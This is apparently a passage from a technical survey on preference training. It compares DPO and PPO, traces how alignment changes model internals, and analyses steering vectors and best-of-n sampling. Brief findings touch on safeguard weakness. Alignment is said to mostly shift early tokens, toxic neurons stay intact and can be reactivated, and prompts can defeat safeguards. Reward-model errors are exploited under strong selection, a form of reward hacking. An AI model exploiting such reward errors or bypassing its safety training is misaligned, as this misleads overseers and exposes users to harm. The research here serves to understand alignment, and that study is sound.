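DPO's safety result depended heavily on its data. When DPO started from a model fine-tuned on a different dataset, only 55.4% of the resulting model's responses were safe. Fine-tuning first on safe responses from SafeRLHF raised this to 71.8%, and removing pairs in which both responses had the same safety label raised it to 95.8%, though it made the model somewhat less helpful. Iterated DPO then nearly eliminated unsafe responses without making the model more helpful. These results support the coverage account, since each step either brought the training pairs closer to the model's own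 responses or removed misleading comparisons.

PPO depended just as heavily on its settings, and an untuned run on code would have made it look ineffective. With a batch size of 64, PPO reduced the share of introductory APPS problems the model solved from 38.6% to 18.0%. Normalising the advantages within each batch brought the figure back to 38.1%, a larger batch raised it to 42.3%, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy raised it to 44.4%. The moving reference loosens the KL penalty, which helps when a difficult task requires the policy to move far from its starting point. On dialogue, the same three changes together raised the evaluation reward only from 0.706 to 0.718.

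The programming results probably overstate the difference between the algorithms. Test cases scored every program PPO wrote almost perfectly accurately, so PPO received much more feedback than DPO got from recorded solutions. Iterated DPO also used the tests, but with only five samples per problem. The DPO model that solved no CodeContests problems was writing meaningless code. Its training seems to have collapsed, so its result is probably not a fair measure of DPO. PPO's advantage also depended on model size. With the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama, PPO solved 29.4% of introductory problems, slightly fewer than the 30.0% solved by the fine-tuned model.

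A year later, Swamy and colleagues also found that online training beat offline DPO, even with a better-tuned baseline. A low learning rate greatly improved offline DPO, and they obtained higher scores for it than earlier papers had. Neither comparison establishes a general ranking, because both used models released in 2023, and the proofs by Shi and colleagues show that either approach can win when both networks are limited.

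### Finding the best answer with few comparisons

Learning which response is best can take far less data than learning the whole target distribution. Every error in the scores distorts the distribution, but the choice of best response changes only if a different response scores highest. Suppose a reward model fitted to the three-response example gives scores of 0, 1.2 and 1.9 instead of 0, 1 and 2. C still ranks first, so a system that always returns the top response makes no error. The tilted distribution at β = 1, however, becomes 38%, 45% and 18% instead of 40%, 39% and 21%.

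Kang uses this to bound the number of comparisons needed to limit the expected loss in true reward from choosing the fitted reward's top response. Under the paper's assumptions, this loss falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, so reducing it to ε takes on the order of log(1/ε) comparisons. Earlier guarantees for recovering the full KL-penalised policy, which Kang cites from Wu and colleagues (2025), require on the order of 1/ε. Cutting the permitted loss by a factor of 100 therefore adds a fixed number of comparisons under Kang's bound but multiplies the number required by 100 under the earlier guarantees.

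The key assumption is a reward gap. For every prompt, the best response must beat every alternative by at least some fixed margin, under the true reward and under every other reward the model could learn. Open-ended writing rarely meets this condition, because a good answer usually has paraphrases that are just as good. Kang replies that people cannot reliably distinguish responses with nearly equal rewards, but the theorem still requires a single best response. It also assumes that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the reward class contains the true reward, and that training finds the exact best fit.

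Even when all this holds, the rate may be slow. The bound on the loss is proportional to exp(−cn), and for pairwise comparisons

c = γ² / (128 (log 2 + 2B)²)

where B is the largest absolute reward and γ is the smallest increase in average training loss caused by a reward that picks wrong winners. With B = 1 and γ = 0.1, each tenfold reduction in the bound takes about 214,000 more comparisons. Actual learning can be much faster than this worst case. In Kang's simulation with six possible responses, the loss fell quickly within 1,000 comparisons, and an exponential curve fitted the decline better than one proportional to 1/n. Kang chose a simulated problem with a clear gap and notes that the simulation does not satisfy all the theorem's assumptions.

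An exact online version of DPO has the same guarantee as online RLHF, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer RLHF over DPO. It also does not provide a way to produce the best response, because its selector takes the maximum over everything the reference model could write, while a practical system can only choose among the responses it generates.

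## What preference training changes inside the model and in its answers

Search has a better chance of replacing preference training if training changes little about what the model tends to write. Researchers have measured how preference training changes the model's token choices, activations and weights.

### Which tokens change

The best-known evidence that the change is small comes from *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023), which compared base models with their chat versions token by token. The chat model answered 1,000 instructions, always choosing its most likely token. At each position, the researchers gave the base model the instruction and the chat model's answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's next token.

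The token produced by the chat version of Llama-2-7B was also the base model's most likely token at 77.7% of positions, and among its three most likely at 92.2%. Across three pairs of models, the chat model's token ranked fourth or lower in the base model's predictions at only about 5% to 8% of positions. These shifted tokens mostly concerned style and safety, such as "Thank", "However", "Here", "sorry" and "Remember". In an answer about the Chihuahua, the base model's most likely tokens already included the breed's name and most of the facts about its size. The shifts also diminished as the answer went on.

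A later safety study by Qi and colleagues, cited in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), found a similar pattern. Aligned models differed from their base models mainly in the first few tokens of a response. If so, alignment does little to stop a harmful answer once it has begun without a refusal.

Even when training shifts only a small share of tokens, the trained model's answers can still be hard to sample from the base model. The test gave the base model the chat model's preceding text at every step, so it measured how well the base model continues a good answer, not how often it starts one. A token ranked fourth or lower has a probability of at most 1/4, because three others are at least as likely. If a 100-token answer has eight such tokens, the base model's chance of producing it is at most 1 in 4⁸, or 1 in 65,536, per attempt. Search doesn't need to find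 that exact wording, but it does need to find an answer of the same quality.

The comparison also mixes supervised fine-tuning with preference training. Of the three chat models, only Llama-2-Chat was trained with RLHF, and the two that had only supervised fine-tuning showed similarly small shifts. Fine-tuning alone may therefore account for much of the change in style. Since search usually samples from a fine-tuned model, its answers would already include that part of the change.

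### How far a prompt can go

Lin and colleagues took their results as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that a base model already has the knowledge it needs and alignment mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. Zhou and colleagues had proposed the hypothesis earlier in 2023, after getting good results from fine-tuning on only 1,000 examples.

A prompt might then be enough. Lin and colleagues wrote one called URIAL, with general instructions and three fixed example answers. The examples start by engaging with the question, list details in order, and close with a summary and any safety warnings. Base models with this prompt were tested on 1,000 instructions and scored for qualities such as helpfulness, factuality and safety. They matched or beat Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had been fine-tuned, and Llama-2-70B-chat, which had been trained with both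 fine-tuning and RLHF.

Prompting has done less well elsewhere. Worked examples in GPT-3's prompt did not close its gap with InstructGPT, though GPT-3 was an older base model. In *MetaSteer*, Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) used DPO to train adapters, small low-rank additions to a model's weight matrices. They tested the adapters on AxBench, where a model must follow an instruction while also expressing a given concept. On a scale from 0 to 2, the adapters scored 1.62 with Llama-3.2-3B, compared with 0.97 for prompting. With Qwen3-4B, the scores were 1.59 and 1.53. In all three model families tested, the larger model had the smaller gap, so more capable models may need less training to do what a prompt asks.

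Prompts also have practical weaknesses. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (Subbiah, Hall and McKeown, 2026) cites evidence that models drift from their instructions in long conversations and that users can write prompts that defeat a model's safeguards.

Whether further training gives a model new abilities or only helps it use those it gained in pretraining is still an open question. *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (2026) cites recent work on how much additional information a model needs to use its pretrained abilities. It also cites a 2026 study in which training on checkable answers expanded a model's reasoning abilities. That is a different kind of training, so the result does not show that preference training adds abilities.

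### The direction of a DPO update

Likelihood displacement arises because a DPO step on one-word answers moves the last hidden state h along the difference between the two tokens' output vectors. To see why, write the next-token probabilities in terms of h and the output vector e for each token:

log π(y|x) = h·e_y − log Σ_k exp(h·e_k)

Suppose that the preferred response is the single token w and the rejected one is the single token l. The sum over all tokens is the same for both, so it cancels when we subtract:

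log π(w|x) − log π(l|x) = h·v, where v = e_w − e_l

If m is the same difference under the reference model, the DPO loss is −log σ(β(h·v − m)), and its gradient with respect to the hidden state is

∇L = −β σ(−β(h·v − m)) v

Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes h along v. The σ factor affects only the size of the push, so the direction stays the same as long as the output vectors don't change.

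In *D-STEER*, Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) use this derivation to argue that DPO as a whole amounts to adding nearly the same vector to every hidden state. But as Jafari and colleagues point out, v depends on the pair of tokens. Preferring "Yes" to "No" gives a different direction from preferring "Sorry" to "Sure". For longer responses, the formula is exact only at the position where the two responses first differ. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the pushes from thousands of pairs add up to a common direction.

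Raina and colleagues measured how DPO training on two dialogue datasets changed the hidden states of a seven-billion-parameter Llama model. For each new prompt, they subtracted the original model's last hidden state from the trained model's. These shifts were nearly parallel, and most had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.96 with their average. Subtracting the average shift from the trained model's hidden states brought its behaviour close to that of the original model.

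One vector thus captured much, but not all, of what DPO did in this model. At a cosine of 0.94, the part of a shift perpendicular to the average is still about a third as long as the whole shift. Raina and colleagues conclude that DPO teaches models to behave and not to believe, but parallel shifts in the last layer are weak evidence about what a model believes.

*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) measured how strongly an internal direction for valence (how positive or negative a state is) influenced the model's choices at four successive checkpoints of OLMo-2-32B. The influence rose markedly at the DPO stage of fine-tuning, which suggests that DPO connected an existing representation to behaviour rather than creating a new one.

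### Toxic features that stay in place

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai et al., 2024) traced a similar effect through individual neurons in GPT-2 medium. Each layer of a language model has a feed-forward block with thousands of neurons. Each neuron has a key vector, which determines how strongly it responds to the hidden state, and a value vector, which it adds to the hidden state in proportion to that response. Lee, Bai and colleagues found neurons whose value vectors promote insults and swear words, then trained the model with DPO to prefer non-toxic text.

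DPO lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 on prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, yet it hardly changed any part of the network, including the toxic value vectors. Tiny changes spread over many neurons together moved the hidden state away from the keys of the toxic neurons, so those neurons responded less. DPO had bypassed the toxic features without removing them. When Lee and colleagues made the keys of seven toxic neurons ten times as long, toxicity rose to 0.458, with no loss of fluency.

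Yang and colleagues corrected part of this account by showing that quieting toxic neurons explains only a minor share of DPO's effect. In four models before DPO, including GPT-2 medium, they set the activity of the 256 most toxic neurons to its level after DPO. This reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity. The rest came from small shifts across the other neurons, slightly more than half of which reduced toxicity while the others increased it. The value vectors again stayed almost the same, so the toxic features remained.

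The same experiments show how much of the effect a single vector can reproduce. Yang and colleagues subtracted a toxicity direction from the last layer's hidden state while the untrained model was writing:

| Model | Toxicity, untrained | With one vector | With DPO | Share of DPO's reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.310 | 0.210 | 70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.335 | 0.241 | 63% |
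| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.260 | 0.245 | 94% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.350 | 0.191 | 50% |

A more detailed method, which adjusted many neurons according to their orientation towards toxicity, matched or beat DPO on all four models. But at those settings, the models' continuations of Wikipedia sentences overlapped less with the real text than those of the DPO models.

### Where steering vectors fall short

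A steering vector is a vector added to a model's hidden state during generation. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) relates steering to training through their effects on a linear layer, which turns its input h into Wh + b. Changing the weights by ΔW and the bias by Δb changes the output by ΔW h + Δb, which depends on the input. A steering vector changes only the bias, so it shifts the output by the same amount for every input. In the paper's experiments, stronger steering increased the model's preference for the target concept until the gain levelled off, but made coherent, relevant answers less likely. Scaling up weight changes produced the same trade-off.

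Steering can still compete with training on a narrow task. La Cava and Tagarelli (2025, *Toward Preference-aligned Large Language Models via Residual-based Model Steering*) computed a steering vector from 100 preference pairs by subtracting the average activation for rejected responses from the average for preferred ones. The vector raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on grade-school mathematics from 72% to 82%. Across five models, such vectors equalled or beat DPO and SimPO trained on up to 10,000 pairs. Computing the vector for the Llama model took 25 seconds, while DPO training took about 40 minutes.

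These scores come from the best steering strength for each model, and slightly stronger steering often made results worse. The tests covered only mathematics and code, where answers can be checked, and used models that had already been fine-tuned and, in most cases, preference-trained. They give little evidence about whether a vector could replace preference training for open-ended answers.

Subbiah and colleagues tested this more directly by adding vectors for 36 stylistic traits to two models, with seven and eight billion parameters. The vectors worked best for traits that affect a whole text, such as a formal tone, bullet points or capital letters for emphasis. They worked poorly for rhyme, screenplay format and the third person. Rhyme matters mostly at the ends of lines, so adding a vector with the same strength at every token suits it badly.

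Many vectors that worked on short questions lost much of their effect when the models wrote summaries or emails. Part of that drop may come from the two settings using different judges and scoring scales. When the researchers combined up to four vectors, each trait became weaker as they added more, whichever method they used to combine them. This is a serious limitation if vectors are to replace preference training, which adjusts many qualities of an answer together.

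*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) offers a way to predict such failures. Across 36 datasets, a steering vector worked better when the differences between positive and negative examples pointed in similar directions. The vector is the average of these differences, so it represents few of them well when they are scattered.

### Six algorithms compared

*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compares the internal effects of PPO, GRPO, DPO, SimPO, KTO and ORPO. KTO learns from single responses labelled good or bad, and ORPO adds a preference term to the supervised fine-tuning loss. The researchers trained low-rank adapters on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, SmolLM3-3B and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, using versions of the UltraFeedback dataset.

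The researchers mainly used a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a layer's activations which of two responses people preferred. KTO made preferred and rejected responses easiest to separate, and GRPO also made them easier to separate than they were in the starting model. PPO and SimPO left separability about the same, while DPO and ORPO reduced it in Llama and Qwen. The researchers also trained networks that break activations into interpretable features and match the features of two models. By this measure, DPO mostly rotated features that the original and trained models shared, while ORPO weakened features related to preference.

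These differences hardly show in the models' answers. On MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark scored out of ten, ORPO cut Llama's average from 6.33 to 2.12 and Qwen's from 7.35 to 5.41. The other methods changed each model's average by at most 0.3 points, and each average comes from only 80 judged turns. KTO, which gave the best separation, slightly lowered all three averages. DPO slightly raised the averages of the two models in which it had reduced separation.

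Sinha and colleagues' results show that different objectives can change a network internally in different ways, but not which changes make answers better. A probe detects information in a layer whether or not the model uses it. ORPO training damaged two of the models, so the changes measured for ORPO may not be representative of what it does when it works. The starting models were already instruction-tuned, so the experiment measured the effect of an additional round of training.

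### How many weights change

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights of public models before and after training. Preference training and reinforcement learning changed only about 5% to 30% of the weights, whereas supervised fine-tuning changed 85% or more. DPO left 81% of the weights unchanged in the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model and 95% in the 70-billion-parameter version. The figures for SimPO and KTO were similar. The one PPO model in the comparison was trained on mathematics, so its result is not evidence about PPO on human preferences.

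The changed weights were spread over nearly all layers, and the change to each weight matrix was nearly full rank. This is compatible with the nearly parallel shifts that Raina and colleagues found, because a high-rank change to the weights can still move the last hidden state in much the same direction across typical prompts. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated a DPO run and updated only the weights that had changed the first time, they got almost exactly the same model.

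Later studies suggest that much of this apparent sparsity comes from rounding. Models usually store and use their weights in bfloat16, a format that keeps only two or three significant digits. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) trained models on mathematics with GRPO. At each step, about 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient, yet about 99% kept the same rounded value. The rounded value changes only when the updates add up to more than roughly 1/256 of the weight. For a weight of 0.02 and a typical step of 0.000003, that takes about 26 steps in the same direction.

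Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, found that the sparsity largely disappeared when they raised the learning rate. They think rounding is only part of the explanation, because separate training runs from the same model tended to change the same weights. Across five runs with different data and algorithms, the overlap in one layer was about 58%, compared with 43% by chance. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that the share of changed weights grows as PPO training continues.

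All three of these later studies used training on checkable answers. The rounding argument should also apply to DPO, since it uses low learning rates too, but these experiments did not test that. The number of changed weights is a poor guide to how easily search could imitate training. In GPT-2 medium, changes too small to noticeably alter any weight halved the toxicity of the model's output.

### Loss of variety

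The tilted distribution can amplify a slight preference among judges, which explains why preference training can make a model's answers more alike. Suppose a reference model gives equal probability to 100 equally good answers, and the reward model scores ten of them 0.3 higher because they use bullet points. Under the Bradley–Terry model, judges would prefer a bulleted answer to an unbulleted one 57% of the time. In the tilted distribution with β = 0.1, each bulleted answer is e³, or about 20, times as likely as each of the other answers. The ten bulleted answers therefore go from 10% of the model's output to 69%. At β = 0.05, they make up 98%.

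Mild optimisation can also increase variety if the reference model's most common answer is poor. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, two samples from the reference model are identical 56% of the time. This falls to 36% under the target at β = 1, as probability moves from A to the rarer responses. With stronger optimisation, it rises to 41% at β = 0.5 and to more than 99.9% at β = 0.1.

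A search method that reached the same target would produce the same repetition. Training can narrow the output further, as it did in Zheng and colleagues' unstable PPO runs. Raina and colleagues found that hidden states in the upper layers became less varied after DPO, but they did not measure the variety of the answers.

When answers can be checked, the cause must be partly different. Correct answers have no small score differences for training to amplify, and the exact target keeps their relative proportions. Losses like the one in the MathIR experiment described earlier therefore come from the training process, and sampling from an unchanged model would avoid them.

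## Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling draws n independent responses from the reference model and returns the one that the reward model scores highest. Its only setting is n. Picking one of the n responses at random would be no better than sampling once, so all of the improvement comes from choosing with the reward model.

### The distribution it produces

The procedure defines a new policy, because every possible response has some probability of being the one returned. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive that probability for the case where no two responses have the same score. Let F(y) be the probability that a single draw from the reference model scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores lower. The best of n draws scores no higher than y only if all n draws do, which has probability F(y)ⁿ.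 Subtracting the probability that all n score lower leaves the probability that y is the winner:

π_n(y|x) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

In the three-response example, best-of-4 returns A only if all four draws are A, which has probability 0.70⁴ = 0.24. The draws contain no C with probability 0.95⁴ = 0.81, so best-of-4 returns B with probability 0.81 − 0.24 = 0.57 and C with probability 0.19. The average reward rises from 0.35 to 0.95, and the KL divergence from the reference model is 0.46 nats.

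A real language model has so many possible responses that F rises almost continuously. The formula then simplifies to

π_n(y|x) ≈ n F(y)^(n−1) π_ref(y|x)

Like the tilted distribution, best-of-n sampling multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows with the score. But this factor depends only on how the response ranks among the reference model's responses, and it is never more than n. With n = 4, a response at the median becomes half as likely, one at the 90th percentile becomes 2.9 times as likely, and the best becomes 4 times as likely.

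### Win rate and divergence

The same reasoning gives the best-of-n response's win rate against one more sample from the reference model when the same reward model is used to select the response and compare the two. If we draw n + 1 responses and set one aside as the opponent, each is equally likely to have the highest score. The best of the other n loses only when the opponent scores highest, which has probability 1/(n + 1), so the win rate is n/(n + 1).

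The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the multiplier n F(y)^(n−1) over the responses that best-of-n returns. For a single draw, F(y) is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, the average of log F(y) is −1/n, so the divergence is

log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

The last two columns of this table assume that the reference model's scores follow a normal distribution.

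| n | Win rate | KL divergence (nats) | Rise in average score (standard deviations) | KL of the tilted distribution with the same average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80.0% | 0.64 | 1.0 | 0.53 |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.84 | 1.8 | 1.56 |
| 64 | 98.5% | 3.17 | 2.3 | 2.75 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 5.91 | 3.2 | 5.25 |

The benefit of extra samples shrinks quickly as n grows. Increasing n from 4 to 16 adds 14 percentage points to the win rate, while increasing it from 64 to 1,000 adds 1.4 points.

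Beirami and colleagues prove that the divergence formula, which many papers treated as exact, is only an upper bound, because a language model can produce the same response more than once. If a model has two equally likely responses, the divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 5.91 at n = 1,000. For a prompt such as "What is the capital of France?", they found that the formula was clearly too high for a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model even at about 20 samples. The formula is accurate when n² times the probability of the most likely response is far below 1, as it usually is for long answers.

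The win rate n/(n + 1) is also an upper bound when ties are possible. In the three-response example, best-of-4 has a win rate of 74% and a divergence of 0.46 nats, while the formulas give 80% and 0.64 nats. Comparisons that relied on the divergence formula overstated the divergence of best-of-n and therefore made it look slightly worse than it was.

### How close it comes to the tilted distribution

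The tilted distribution with the same average reward as best-of-4 gives A 33%, B 40% and C 27%. It diverges from the reference model by 0.40 nats, compared with 0.46 for best-of-4, and no other policy reaches that average reward with less divergence. A tilted distribution that diverges by 0.46 nats has an average reward of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for best-of-4. However, best-of-4 has a slightly higher win rate at that divergence, winning 74% of comparisons while the tilted distribution wins 73%.

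Best-of-n does well on win rate because it uses only the order of the scores, and a win rate depends only on that order. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, worked out which policy has the highest win rate at each level of KL divergence. It is a tilted distribution in which the response's rank F(y) replaces its reward:

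π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(c F(y))

where a larger c means a larger divergence. The multiplier for best-of-n is proportional to exp((n − 1) log F(y)), so the two differ only in having F(y) or its logarithm in the exponent. When n is large, both policies put nearly all their probability on responses with F(y) close to 1, and there log F(y) is almost equal to F(y) − 1. Even for small n the difference is minor. It is largest at n = 2, where best-of-n wins 66.7% of comparisons and the best possible policy with the same divergence about 67.6%.

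How closely best-of-n matches the tilted distribution for the original reward depends on the distribution of scores. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) prove in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* that, for continuous scores, the two are identical only when there is a highest possible score and responses' shortfalls from it are exponentially distributed. In that case, if the average shortfall is s, best-of-n equals the tilted distribution with β = s/(n − 1).

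With normally distributed scores, the match is close but not exact, as the last column of the table shows. Tilting a normal distribution with standard deviation σ raises its mean by σ²/β, so the β that matches best-of-16 is σ/1.77, or 0.57σ, and the β that matches best-of-1,000 is 0.31σ. Drawing about 60 times as many samples only roughly halves β. Under strong assumptions, *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) derives a similar approximation, in which the effective β shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√(log n).

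Best-of-n can also match the tilted distribution poorly. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three responses whose probabilities are 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and whose rewards are 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. The third response is far better than the other two, but best-of-4 uses only the ranking of the rewards, so most of the probability it takes from the first response goes to the second. It reaches an average reward of 0.24 at a divergence of 0.42 nats, while the tilted distribution reaches the same average at 0.21 nats. In this example, best-of-n comes close to the optimum only at around 50 samples, when it nearly always finds the third response.

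### Long responses

Another argument that best-of-n is near-optimal applies to long responses. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a model draws every token independently and that the reward is a sum of per-token rewards. If the allowed divergence is fixed at δ nats per token and best-of-n draws n = exp(mδ) samples of length m, the divergence per token between best-of-n and the tilted distribution goes to zero as m grows. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extended the proof to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones, with a reward that is a sum over neighbouring contexts.

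These theorems help explain why best-of-n performs so well against reinforcement learning in experiments, but they apply at sample sizes too large to be practical. Allowing 0.1 nats per token takes about 22,000 samples for a 100-token answer and 485 million for a 200-token answer. Yang and colleagues' simulations are more informative about practical sample sizes. With randomly chosen probabilities and rewards over more than 1,000 possible responses, best-of-n stayed within 0.01 nats of the tilted distribution for every n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten possible responses, the difference stayed below 0.5 nats.

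### What "nearly optimal" leaves out

All of these results use the same score to choose the response and to judge it. Suppose a reward model ranks responses perfectly, except that one response in 1,000 is bad but scores above every good one. It would order about 99.8% of random pairs correctly. Best-of-4 would return a bad response 0.4% of the time, but best-of-1,000 would do so 63% of the time. Judged by the reward model's scores, best-of-1,000 would still win 99.9% of its comparisons.

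*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) analyses the win rate under the true reward and bounds how far best-of-n falls short of any better policy. One part of the bound grows roughly as nε, where ε is the rate at which the reward model and the true reward disagree about pairs of reference samples. It grows with n because best-of-n can make a misjudged response up to n times as likely. The other part shrinks as n grows, because more samples make it easier to find the responses that the better policy favours. With the best choice of n, the guarantee is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible for any method that only samples and scores.

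This appears to conflict with *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, which shows that even a well-tuned best-of-n can fall short of the best achievable result. But the two papers use different measures. That paper uses average true reward, which a few responses with very large errors can change a great deal. Those responses have little effect on a win rate, because each comparison is only a win, a loss or a tie. Which result is more relevant depends on whether the size of a mistake matters. Gui and colleagues accept that win rate is the wrong goal when rewards have an absolute scale and a large win should count for more than a small one.

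KL divergence is also an imperfect measure of side effects. When Gui and colleagues trained 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia models on dialogue, they found that estimated divergence didn't reflect large differences in response length. Best-of-8 achieved a high win rate with little change in length. DPO and IPO models nearly doubled the average length when they won about as often as a model trained to imitate best-of-8. An existing reward model both ranked the samples and decided the winners, so the experiment doesn't show how best-of-8 would have performed with an inaccurate score.

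### Soft and Poisson best-of-n

In ordinary best-of-n, the number of samples determines the strength of optimisation. A developer who draws 64 samples to improve the chance of finding a good answer must also take the one with the highest score. Soft best-of-n lets the developer set the number of samples and the strength of optimisation separately. Like Q-Probe, it picks one of the n responses with probability proportional to exp(r/β), where r is the response's score. Raising β moves the result from ordinary best-of-n towards a single random sample.

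*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* shows how quickly this approaches the tilted distribution π*. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, the divergence of π* from the soft best-of-n distribution is at most

(e^(1/β) + e^(−1/β) − 2) / (4n)

To guarantee a divergence of at most 0.1 nats, a developer needs 14 samples at β = 0.5, about 370 at β = 0.2 and about 55,000 at β = 0.1. Soft best-of-n can therefore follow the target with few samples under mild optimisation, but it needs many under strong optimisation because the best responses must still appear among the samples.

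*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) introduced best-of-Poisson, which still picks the highest-scoring sample but randomises the number of samples. It draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-n with that many samples. Because μ need not be a whole number, the strength of optimisation can vary smoothly, whereas ordinary best-of-n jumps from 0 nats at n = 1 to 0.19 nats at n = 2.

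Averaging over the random number of samples also brings the distribution closer to an exponential tilt. The multiplier for a response with rank u = F(y) becomes

(μu + 1) exp(μ(u − 1))

When scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Best-of-Poisson diverges from the reference model by at most 0.007 nats more than the tilted distribution with the same average score. The excess for ordinary best-of-n reaches about 0.02 nats at small n, so there was little room for improvement. Khalaf and colleagues argue that assuming evenly spread scores loses little generality, since a developer can replace each score with its rank. But Best-of-Poisson then approximates a different target, the policy with the best win rate, and still ignores how far apart the original scores are.

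### Thresholds and early rejection

Other variants change when sampling stops. Beirami and colleagues analyse one called rewind-and-repeat, which draws responses one at a time until one reaches a chosen score. If one response in 16 reaches it, the method takes 16 draws on average and wins 96.9% of comparisons, compared with 94.1% for best-of-16. Its divergence is also larger, at 2.77 nats instead of 1.84. At a divergence of 2.77 nats, best-of-n could use 42 samples and win 97.7%. Rewind-and-repeat therefore gets more reward than best-of-n for the same average computation, but less for the same divergence.

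Sriraman and Block use nearly the same distribution to limit the damage from reward errors. Their method draws N responses, keeps the highest-scoring N/M, and returns one of these at random. In the large-N limit, no response becomes more than M times as likely as in ordinary sampling. In the example with one misjudged response in 1,000, M = 16 would keep the rate of bad answers at about 1.6%. Developers still have to choose M, and Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the usual choice where people can tune n.

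Best-of-n sampling can use less compute if it stops generating weak responses early. In *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024) found that a reward model's score for an unfinished response correlates with its score for the finished one. In one example, they generated 1,000 responses with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and scored each after 256 tokens. Stopping every response that scored lower at 256 tokens than the eventual winner did would have saved about 85.5% of the tokens and returned the same answer.

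Nobody knows the winner's partial score in advance, so their algorithm uses the available memory to decide when to drop responses. It starts with a very large batch, possibly thousands of responses, and drops the lowest-scoring fraction each time the processor is about to run out of memory. On prompts from the AlpacaFarm dataset, ordinary best-of-n needed between 16 and 32 GPUs to achieve the same reward in a similar time as early rejection on one GPU. The algorithm may drop an answer that starts badly and ends well, especially since developers normally train reward models on complete responses.

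### Closed models and rare answers

Ordinary best-of-n needs only finished responses and their scores, so it works through a commercial interface that returns only text. Soft best-of-n, best-of-Poisson and the threshold methods need no further access, but early rejection does because the system must score responses and stop them partway through. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) also points out that when preferences change, a developer has to update only the reward model.

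Best-of-n struggles when the reference model rarely produces good answers. If good answers have a total probability of p, the chance that at least one appears among n samples is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each sample has probability p = 0.01 of being a good answer, 69 samples give an even chance of finding one. At p = 0.0001, an even chance takes about 6,900 samples and a 95% chance about 30,000. Sun and colleagues give 4 to 128 as the practical range for n, but say that matching the best post-training methods may take between 1,000 and 60,000 samples. At p = 0.0001, 128 samples have a 1.3% chance of including a good answer. These calculations assume that the reward model gives the good answer the highest score when it appears.

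A better selection rule doesn't remove this limit. Sriraman and Block construct cases in which the reward model is perfect and a better policy makes some responses up to M times as likely as the reference model does. Any method that only samples responses from the reference model and scores them then needs on the order of M samples, up to logarithmic factors, to come close to that policy's win rate.

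## Steering an answer while it is being written

Best-of-n can return a good answer only if the reference model generates one from start to finish. Guided decoding instead adjusts the choice of each token. Suppose the target distribution makes the right token twice as likely as the reference model does at each of 20 steps. The whole response is then 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely as under the reference model, so rejection sampling on complete responses needs about a million draws to accept one. A sampler that corrects each token needs about two draws per token, or 40 token draws in total. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that this saving can grow exponentially with response length. Achieving it requires knowing at every step how each possible next token affects the rewards of the finished responses.

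### The exact token-by-token rule

Under the tilted distribution, a complete response y has probability π_ref(y|x) exp(r/β)/Z(x). The probability that a response begins with a given prefix s is the sum of this over all responses that begin with s:

π*(s|x) = π_ref(s|x) × E[exp(r/β) | s] / Z(x)

The expectation is over the reference model's completions of s. Now define the value of the prefix as

V(s) = β log E[exp(r/β) | s]

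so that the expectation equals exp(V(s)/β). The probability of a next token t is the probability of the longer prefix st divided by that of s:

π*(t|x, s) = π_ref(t|x, s) exp(V(st)/β) / exp(V(s)/β)

The denominator is the same for every next token t. The sampler can therefore multiply each next-token probability by exp(V(st)/β), rescale the results to sum to 1, and draw a token. Responses sampled this way follow π* exactly.

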